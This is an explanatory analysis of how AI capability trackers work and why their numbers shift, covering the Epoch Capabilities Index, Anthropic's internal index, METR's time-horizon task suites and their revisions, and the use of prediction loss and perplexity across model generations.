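The value entered for a perfect score can affect a model's estimated capability. Suppose a benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and noise of 10 points at the middle of its range. If this is the model's only score, the formulas put its best-fitting capability about 21 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty when a perfect score is entered as 99.9%, and about 17 points above when it is entered as 99%. This arbitrary choice shifts the estimate by about four points, equivalent to more than three months of progress. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but less so for the best models, which have more perfect scores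 and fewer informative ones.

#### Preparing the scores

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports results for 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and the highest possible score as 100%. On a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%.

Known errors in a benchmark lower the highest score a model can get. Epoch AI found that 43% of the questions in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 were faulty, so that maximum was about 57%. GPT-5's score of 27% on that version therefore counts as about 47%. Without this correction, the faulty questions would have been treated as very hard ones in the fit.

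Epoch AI treats the corrected version of FrontierMath as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty and slope, which is safer than combining its scores with the old version's under the same name. If a model has scores on both versions, the fit uses only the score from the newer version, so the two versions are linked only indirectly, through other benchmarks.

For each model, Epoch AI takes the best score on each benchmark across reasoning settings and providers. This suits an index of the most that models can do, but a model tested at more settings has more chances of a lucky result. If testers try more settings on newer models, taking the best score adds a slight upward drift to the index over time.

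The 2025 fit of the index excluded METR's time horizons and still explained 85% of the variation in their logarithms. The current index includes them as an input, so its agreement with METR's series is weaker evidence.

### Why old scores move

Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's ECI can shift slightly even when its own data have not changed, because Epoch fits all the data at once. A new model's results can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which changes the estimated capability of every other model that took it.

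In the 2025 paper, for example, GPT-4 moved from 1.60 to 1.62 and GPT-5 from 2.65 to 2.61 when Ho and colleagues added the 100 or so scores from before 2023. The gap between them shrank by 6%, from 1.05 to 0.99 units, although neither model had been run on a new test.

The shifts can be larger over a longer period. The table converts three capabilities from the 2025 paper to ECI points with the formula above and compares them with the values that Epoch AI published in September 2026:

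| Model | Released | From the 2025 fit | September 2026 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 138.3 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 141.2 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.7 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

Each change is small compared with the rise over the whole record. But the gain from o1-mini to o1, which came out three months apart, doubled from 2.9 points to 6.0, so the pace of progress in late 2024 looks very different in each version. Part of the difference may come from the reasoning settings used for each model.

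The anchors add another way for scores to change. Suppose a refit raises GPT-5's underlying capability from 2.65 to 2.70 and changes nothing else. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, so other models' scores change instead. A model at 3.20 drops from 163.1 to 161.2, and the growth rate falls from 13.1 to 12.4 points a year. For the same reason, the Bayesian index gives its two anchor models no uncertainty, and any uncertainty about their positions appears in the other models' intervals.

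Analysts can avoid some of these problems by comparing growth rates only within one version of the index. A change in the anchors stretches the whole scale evenly, so the ratio between the growth rates of two periods stays the same.

#### Archived forecasts

These revisions complicate published forecasts. Epoch AI's profile page for the researcher who leads work on the index, *Alexander Barry*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in mid-September 2026. Five weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the same model at 166 in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October. Epoch AI estimated recent frontier progress at 14 points a year, so two points equal about seven weeks of progress. A forecast that the frontier would reach 166 by some date could therefore come true earlier only because the index had changed.

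GPT-6 Astra led in September with a score of 166. In November, a week after the switch to the Bayesian method, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. The eight-point difference reflects two months of new data and a change of method as well as real progress, so it doesn't measure how much better the newer model is.

The question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* on the forecasting site Manifold settles on the latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch AI has revised its method or benchmarks. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the person who settles the question may adjust them to keep them comparable. Forecasters therefore have to predict Epoch AI's revisions as well as AI progress.

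A better record of a forecast would include the date of the data, the code version and the index values of a few well-known models at the time. Anyone could then rerun the old method, adding only the new model's scores, and compare the result with the prediction. The code is public, but the index has grown from the 41 benchmarks described in Epoch AI's *Overview* to 59.

### Where one number falls short

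Every benchmark's curve rises with capability, so the fit predicts that a model with a higher ECI will do better on every benchmark than a model with a lower one, but real models often don't follow this pattern.

Ho and colleagues looked at where their predictions failed. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that developers aim for different skills.

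They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who looked for the combinations of benchmarks that explain most of the differences between models. The main combination was close to the general scale. Burnham called the next one "Claudiness" because it combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. They use the same scale as the general index, so a mathematics score of 170 means a model does as well on mathematics as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower on the general index, at 164, but higher in software, at 167.

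The order of the leading models therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks. If Epoch AI added many programming tests in one year, Claude models would rise relative to their rivals without improving. The effect on the long trend is smaller, because gaps of a few points correspond to only months of progress and the frontier has risen by far more than a few points. But a shift in the mix could still look like a brief change in the rate of progress.

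Ho and colleagues reply that one number predicts most scores well despite these exceptions. It explained 71% of the variation on average across benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% across those with more than 40. They chose a single scale mainly to see whether the simplest version of the method would give useful results.

This is good support for using the index to measure long-run progress, but weaker support for using it to rank the best models. The figures cover models ranging from small ones from 2023 to the frontier, and such a wide range of ability inflates the figures, just as it inflates correlations between tests.

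#### Four scales and human baselines

The single scale fails most clearly when it is used to compare people with models. Most people score near-perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of people and models can be right for both tests.

A summer 2026 extension of the index scores every test-taker on four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the weighted sum replaces the single capability in the curve. The extension's developers named the abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering, based on the benchmarks that depend most on each. The extension also includes nine levels of human test-taker, from average people to committees of experts.

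The best models ranked above every human level in scientific knowledge. They probably ranked above average people but below experts in fluid intelligence. The four scales also predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale.

The drawback is that the data determine much less. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the first runs of the fit produced different sets of scales. The developers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones. The runs then agreed on the scales, but four out of ten still placed the human levels differently.

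The second assumption builds some progress into the estimates, which is a problem for measuring a trend. It has the most influence where data are sparse. Nobody had run the frontier models on the old question-answering tests that define the fourth scale, so their positions on that scale came from the assumption rather than from scores. The ordinary index gives less detail about each model, but its trend doesn't depend on assumptions about time.

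### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), to watch for changes in the pace of its models' progress. It introduced the AECI in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic fits the index to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Unlike Epoch AI, it scores each configuration of a model separately, then uses the best one for the trend.

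Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores, even though the two indices use nearly the same method.

A thin connection between two halves of the data works like model M in the small example. Thousands of scores may fix the positions of models within each half, but the distance between the halves depends on a few shared results. If four shared models gave offsets with a standard deviation of 4 points, the estimated distance would have a standard error of 4/√4 = 2 points. If those offsets were correlated at 0.5, as they might be for models from one developer, the error would be about 3.2 points, or nearly three months of progress. Adding internal benchmarks can reduce this error only if outside models are tested on them too.

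Comparisons among Claude models are safer. An error in the join moves the scores of all the models on the internal side together, so the differences between them don't change. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's figures for a trend through eight of its models, which rises by 13.6 points a year. The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above this line and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above.

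Even these differences could contain some of the error if the older Claude models' positions on the scale come from public scores and the newer models' positions come from internal scores. The join would then fall in the middle of Anthropic's own trend, and a 3-point error could look like a jump in capability. Checking this would require knowing which tests were used to score each model.

Mythos Preview's position is also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it, so few scores lay on the steep part of a curve. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got wide error bars. These refits measure how much the result depends on individual benchmarks in the collection, but not how it would change with a different collection. Anthropic names the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.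 It used the tests it already tracked internally, which avoids picking them to suit the result but may still favour skills the company works on.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic published the scores as a chart without a table, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off the chart. Anthropic was still reporting the index in July 2026, in the system card for Claude Opus 5. If it published just the results for the models and benchmarks that connect the two halves, others could estimate the error from joining them, and Anthropic could keep its internal test questions private.

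## Changing the task suite behind METR's time horizons

Epoch AI and Anthropic estimate a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it, whereas METR measures how long a skilled person needs for each task. METR then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is the model's *time horizon*.

Every task therefore has its own place on a scale of minutes, so METR can add or drop tasks without needing shared questions to align the scale. But horizons from two suites are comparable only if an hour-long task in one is about as hard for AI as an hour-long task in the other. METR's January 2026 revision of its suite provides a test of this.

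### From task results to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Example or content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data between formats |
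| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Machine-learning research engineering |

The researchers paid professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks against the clock, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempted every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail. For each model, they fitted the curve

probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)),

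where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is a slope. This is the same S-shaped curve that testing specialists use for single questions, except that the logarithm of human time replaces the difficulty that they would estimate from the answers.

A model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1 should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

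Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so the fit gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a single task instead of 16 times.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and the model's chance of success on an individual two-hour task may be far from 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest.

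Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against release date, and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025 (95% interval 166 to 240 days). They are more confident in this trend than in any single horizon, because the errors are highly correlated across models. If the hour-long tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth between models is less affected. Changing the suite partway through a series makes the trend less reliable, because the old and new models may then have different errors.

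Even within the original suite, METR timed the SWAA tasks differently from the others, and success rates jump at about one minute, where SWAA ends and HCAST begins. When Kwa and colleagues left out SWAA, growth in time horizons over 2023–2025 was about 20% faster than the full 2019–2025 rate.

### The January 2026 revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original suite (TH1) with a larger one (TH1.1):

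| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks that people had completed against the clock | 6 | 5 |
| Models with a horizon | 33 | 14 |

METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. The problems METR had found were mostly confusing instructions, scoring errors, or ways for a model to pass without doing the work. The 102 original tasks left unchanged make up less than half of the new suite.

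METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models. It left out the rest because developers had withdrawn some, others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed extensive changes to the software that runs them.

The larger suite gave narrower intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. It also changed the estimates themselves. METR's table gives both values for seven models, in minutes:

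| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

### Splicing the two suites

A ratio splice would adjust the series very little, because the average shift in natural logarithms is −0.04 (a factor of 0.96), with a standard error of 0.17. An analyst who looked only at this average would conclude that the change of suite hadn't caused a break.

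But the horizons of the two weakest models fell, while those of the five stronger ones rose. A line fitted to the logarithms of the old and new horizons has a slope of 1.26, with a standard error of 0.07. Mean-sigma linking gives a slope of 1.27. On the fitted line, a horizon of about an hour stays the same, 5 minutes becomes 2.6 minutes, and 4 hours becomes 5.8 hours.

A slope of 1.26 stretches every difference between models by 26% on a log scale, so growth should look 26% faster on the new suite. METR's trend since 2023 changed by just that amount:

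| Trend | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Change in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | about 0% |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | +26% |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | +23% |

METR describes the change in doubling time from 165 to 131 days as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, but the growth rate is about 26% higher (165/131 = 1.26). Horizons grew 4.6-fold a year on the old suite and 6.9-fold a year on the new one.

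Since 2024, time horizons have grown tenfold per year on TH1 and 17-fold per year on TH1.1. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, which discusses the revision, puts current growth at about tenfold per year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Comparisons between periods like this should use rates from the same suite, because the revision alone changes the rate since 2024 from tenfold to 17-fold.

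The data from the seven models don't establish that a straight line is the right correction. No model has a TH1 horizon between 8.5 and 56 minutes, so the slope comes almost entirely from the gap between the two GPT-4 models and the five stronger ones. Among those five, the shift hardly depends on the TH1 horizon and averages +23%. A line would fit the data, but so would a drop for all models below some horizon and a constant rise above it. The two corrections give similar results for the models in the table but different results for a model with a horizon of 20 minutes or several days.

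METR notes that the new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so their results should be closer together than that, which makes falling within the interval less reassuring than it sounds. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it considers the small change in what the series measures worth accepting for a better suite.

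### Why the trend since 2019 hardly changed

The doubling time since 2019 is almost the same under both versions, but this doesn't show that the two suites agree, because the trends share three of their earliest points. METR had no TH1.1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used their TH1 horizons in both trends.

These points also strongly affect the slope of the fitted line, because a point's effect on the slope grows with its distance from the middle of the record. In a record that starts in 2019, the GPT-4 models are close to the middle, so lowering their horizons barely changes the slope. The later models' horizons rose, but by at most 0.63 doublings, compared with the 13 doublings between GPT-2's 2 seconds and Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

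The GPT-4 models come first in a record that starts in 2023. The revision lowered their time horizon estimates by an average of 0.9 doublings and raised those of the five later models by 0.3, which adds 1.2 doublings to the growth between the two groups. The groups came out about two years apart, so the increase is roughly 0.6 doublings a year. METR's fitted rate rose by the same amount, from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings a year.

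Reusing the old horizon for GPT-2 is probably harmless. That horizon is 2 seconds, so the estimate depends mostly on the SWAA tasks, and all the added tasks came from HCAST. Reusing GPT-3.5's horizon is less certain to be harmless because the model came out only a year before GPT-4, whose horizon changed a lot. Running GPT-3.5 on the new suite would have been a useful check, but METR would first have had to adapt its software to a much older kind of model.

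### Changing the testing software separately

METR ran TH1 on Vivaria, a system it built in 2023, and TH1.1 on Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems, and three of them on the new tasks with both systems. Those three have all four combinations (horizons in minutes):

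| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks raised the horizon by 23% on Vivaria and 53% on Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. The size of each effect therefore depends on which change comes first, and testing the software on one suite doesn't fully show its effect on another.

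How much of the fall in time horizon is due to the software and how much to the tasks depends on which changes first, most clearly for GPT-4o. If the software changes first, it accounts for a fall of 35% and the tasks for 17%. If the tasks change first, they account for 35% and the software for 17%. This split is rough because the figures for the new tasks are rounded to whole minutes.

For the other two models, on the old tasks only, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with Inspect, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. Across all five models, the average shift is −6%, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

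METR also compared success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, probably because they were sensitive to its prompts and tools. Only three tasks showed a significant difference, and METR found no pattern among the outliers.

METR concludes that the software caused a relatively small share of the total change. The horizons of two of the three models run on the new suite barely changed, which supports this. But the results from the five models run on the old suite are less conclusive. A line fitted to their horizons has a slope of 1.13, with a standard error of 0.09, and depends heavily on GPT-4o. The software might have caused none of the tilt between the two series or a substantial part of it. Testing a few more weak models on both systems would have reduced this uncertainty, but METR's design is still much better than changing the suite and the software together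 and guessing the effect of each.

### The modelling correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its statistical model. No task or model had changed, but the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. In a note later that month, METR explained that the fit had included a penalty on steep slopes. Instead of choosing the curve that made the observed results most probable, it had maximised

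10 × log-likelihood − β²,

where the log-likelihood measures how well the curve explains the results. The second term makes β too small and the curve too shallow.

A shallower curve raises the horizons of strong models and lowers those of weak ones. If a strong model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and the suite has few longer ones, the curve has to be extended down to 50%. The horizon is then 4^(1/β) hours, which is 4 hours for a slope of 1 and 5.7 hours for a slope of 0.8. If a weak model succeeds on 20% of one-minute tasks, the curve has to be extended up to 50%, and the same change in slope lowers the horizon from 15 seconds to 11. The mistake therefore made growth look slightly too fast.

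METR had kept the result of every attempt, so it could correct the error without a splice by recalculating all the horizons with the new formula. Charts that combine old and new downloads can still mislead. If someone had added a corrected horizon to a chart saved in February, a 20% reduction from the correction would have looked like a loss of 0.32 doublings, or about six weeks of progress at the TH1.1 rate since 2023.

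#### Failures on very short tasks

The correction drew attention to how much the horizon depends on the shape of the curve. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. Real models occasionally do, and these failures make the whole fitted curve shallower.

METR tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve dropped more steeply on long tasks. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

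METR tried about ten other curves and fitting methods. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices gave 50% horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5. A logistic curve with one slope for all models best predicted results left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian found the same advantage for a common slope in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), and then replaced the straight-line dependence on log human time with a flexible curve.

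### The ceiling at 16 hours

TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, and most of its tasks soon became too easy for the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

The problem was already visible with Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for its time horizon. The top is 12 times the bottom, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023. The bottom equals the TH1.1 estimate for Opus 4.5, a model released two and a half months earlier. The comparison between the two models is more certain than this suggests, because they were tested on the same tasks and their estimates share much of the error.

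Few tasks still distinguish between models as capable as Opus 4.6. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take humans more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably, according to Cotra. With so few long tasks, individual tasks can have a large effect on a model's estimated horizon. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, and leaving out those 34 cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, the difference is 5 to 10%.

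Almost all of Opus 4.6's improvement over Opus 4.5 on the published tasks came from RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, which involves training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Leaked answers could produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects instead that Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation, which RE-Bench tests. If so, its high time horizon partly reflects the mix of long tasks in the suite.

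Dropping horizons above the ceiling removes the strongest models and makes growth look slower, while using their exact estimates makes the end of the trend line very uncertain. It is better to record only that these horizons are above 16 hours, and fit the trend with a method for *censored* data. Such a method penalises a line that puts one of these models well below 16 hours, but doesn't favour 20 hours over 40.

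The series also has gaps. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without horizons. It says that it has limited capacity and that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models.

### How long the tasks take people

METR compares its task suites using human completion times as a fixed scale, so errors in those times can distort a trend even when the models are tested perfectly. The discussion so far has treated these times as exact.

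The revision made the scale less certain. In the original suite, researchers had estimated the human time for 21 tasks, or about 12%. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in TH1.1 use an expert's value instead of measured times. Among tasks of 8 hours or more, which matter most for new models, the share with estimated rather than measured times rose from 8 of 14 to 26 of 31.

METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks to see how much people's completion times vary. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of 3 of the true time, and about 80% of the researchers' estimates were within a factor of 4. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but this isn't possible for tasks that nobody completed.

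#### Random errors

Random errors in human times flatten the fitted curve, just as noise in an old instrument flattens a regression line. The errors mix short tasks in with long ones, so success appears to fall more gradually with length than it does. For the strongest models, a flatter curve means a longer horizon. The human times for the longest tasks are also likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to rank among the longest.

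METR estimated how much errors in the human times affect the horizons. It made many copies of the data with extra random errors in those times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The effect was small for models before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would make recent growth look slower. METR considers the result very uncertain and can't rule out a reduction anywhere between 0 and 60%.

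A simpler check is to treat every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. Doing so lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%, and some were still above 8 hours, so the long horizons are not due only to a few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated.

#### Systematic errors

An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor has the same effect as changing the unit of time. If all the people METR timed took twice as long as a typical professional, all the horizons would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

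The choice of people used to time the tasks can greatly change the measured horizons. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on a set of real fixes to METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR's horizons are therefore based on how long the tasks would take someone with little knowledge of the project, such as a new hire. A suite timed by maintainers would give far shorter horizons for the same models.

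Errors that vary with task length can distort the trend more. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each fix takes, and Kwa and colleagues used these to calculate horizons. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. One likely reason is that the estimates for the easiest fixes were too low, at least for the time contractors would need, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth appear too fast.

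In November 2026, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. The analysis allowed for the small number of attempts per task, the failed attempts and the tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

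Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so the average is shorter when slow workers give up. This happens much more on long tasks. In the original data, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the short SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias that can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger workers, the human times for those tasks are too short, and so are the horizons of the best models. Suppose a measured horizon of 12 hours should be 24 hours, while a horizon of 4 minutes is correct. Growth between the two would then be 8.5 doublings instead of 7.5, so the true growth rate would be 13% higher. METR could check this with records of which workers attempted which tasks, and ErnestScribbler has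 asked for them.

### The November 2026 suite

METR responded to the ceiling with new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public models on the abilities that could speed up AI research.

METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

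The longer tasks let the suite measure longer horizons, but their results are hard to connect to the older ones. A model with a horizon of a few minutes would fail all of them, so only recent models can link the two sets of results. It is also hard to check how long the tasks take humans, since timing several professionals on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive.

Suppose a trend runs for three years, and the horizons in the last nine months depend on long tasks whose human times are overestimated by a factor of two. The error creates a false step of one doubling, and the formula for such a step gives an added slope of 6 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 3 = 0.375 doublings a year. A true doubling time of 5 months would then appear as 4.3 months. Timing several people on even a few of the very long tasks would help, especially if some of them had also worked on the shorter tasks.

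On some of the open-ended tasks, the problem is instead that a program can't check success, so the result depends on the judges as well as on the model. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. On another open-ended task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

If METR put such tasks on the same curve as its coding tasks, the human completion times would not reflect the extra difficulty for AI. Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy tasks of the same length. A suite with a larger share of messy tasks would therefore give shorter horizons for the same models, and switching to it partway through a series would look like a slowdown. But Kwa and colleagues also found similar trends on the more and less messy halves of their suite. Separate horizons for the two kinds of task would show whether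 this is still true, and would keep a change in the mix from affecting the growth rate.

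## Prediction loss as a measure that spans model generations

METR and Epoch AI have to keep adding harder tests because the old ones become too easy for newer models. Another approach is to measure how well a model predicts a fixed text, which works for both the weakest and the strongest language models. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a record of these measurements, going back to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1 respectively. Both cover *base models*, which have finished pretraining but not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

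### Loss and perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* on a text is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

where n is the number of tokens predicted and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 5% after "I", "like" 40% after "I really", and "chocolate" 2% after "I really like". The negative logarithms are 3.00, 0.92 and 3.91, so the loss is 2.61.

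*Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, here 13.6. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens. *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, traces the term to a 1977 paper by Frederick Jelinek and three colleagues at IBM. They wanted a better measure of a speech-recognition task's difficulty than vocabulary size, because a thousand words are easier to recognise if some nearly always follow certain others. OpenAI's chart shows "log-perplexity", another name for the loss.

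Loss also measures compression. An ideal compression program needs −log₂ p bits to store a token that the model gave probability p, so the same text takes up less space when the model has a lower loss.

### Why loss separates weak and strong models

Prediction loss can show improvement that a test of a model's best guess misses. If a model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 10% but still ranks another token first, it scores zero on the test both times, while its loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 2.3. If a stronger model goes from 98% to 99%, both answers count as correct, but the loss on that token halves. Any long text also mixes easy and hard tokens, so weak models can improve on punctuation and common phrases, and strong ones on tokens that depend on understanding the whole document.

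Loss has a floor because nobody could fully predict some tokens, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable. The floor is unknown for any real text, so it is hard to judge how much of an improvement a given fall represents. A fall from 0.90 to 0.75 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only a quarter if it were 0.30. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, loss therefore ranks models more reliably than it measures the gaps between them.

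### Tokenizers and bits per byte

The *tokenizer* is the program that cuts text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how much text each token covers. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a file of 1,000,000 bytes into 300,000 tokens and another cuts it into 250,000. Two models, one with each tokenizer, predict the file equally well, and each has a total loss of 270,000. The first model's loss per token is 0.90 and the second's is 1.08, so the second looks 20% worse.

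Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens removes the difference:

bits per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / (number of bytes × ln 2).

Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts natural logarithms to bits. The first model has a loss of 0.90 × 300,000 / (1,000,000 × 0.693) = 0.39 bits per byte, and the second has a loss of 1.08 × 250,000 / (1,000,000 × 0.693) = 0.39 bits per byte.

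OpenAI's published loss curve may need this correction. The company switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the curve doesn't adjust for the change. According to 字母榜, loss fell by 0.025 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, less than 3% of GPT-4's loss. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 3% fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, the true fall on GPT-4's scale was about 0.05, twice the reported fall. The much steeper fall of 2026 would hardly change, provided that all the models since GPT-4o use the same tokenizer.

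### Breaks that bits per byte cannot repair

A new evaluation text changes the measured loss even if the tokenizer stays the same, because some texts are more predictable than others. A glossary by the company ZeroEntropy puts the perplexity of strong recent models at 5 to 10 on varied text, while OpenAI's models range from about 2.1 to 2.7 on OpenAI's own code. Running several old models on the new text allows the two series to be spliced. This is easier for a developer than for an outside tester, because the developer can keep its old base models after it stops selling the finished products.

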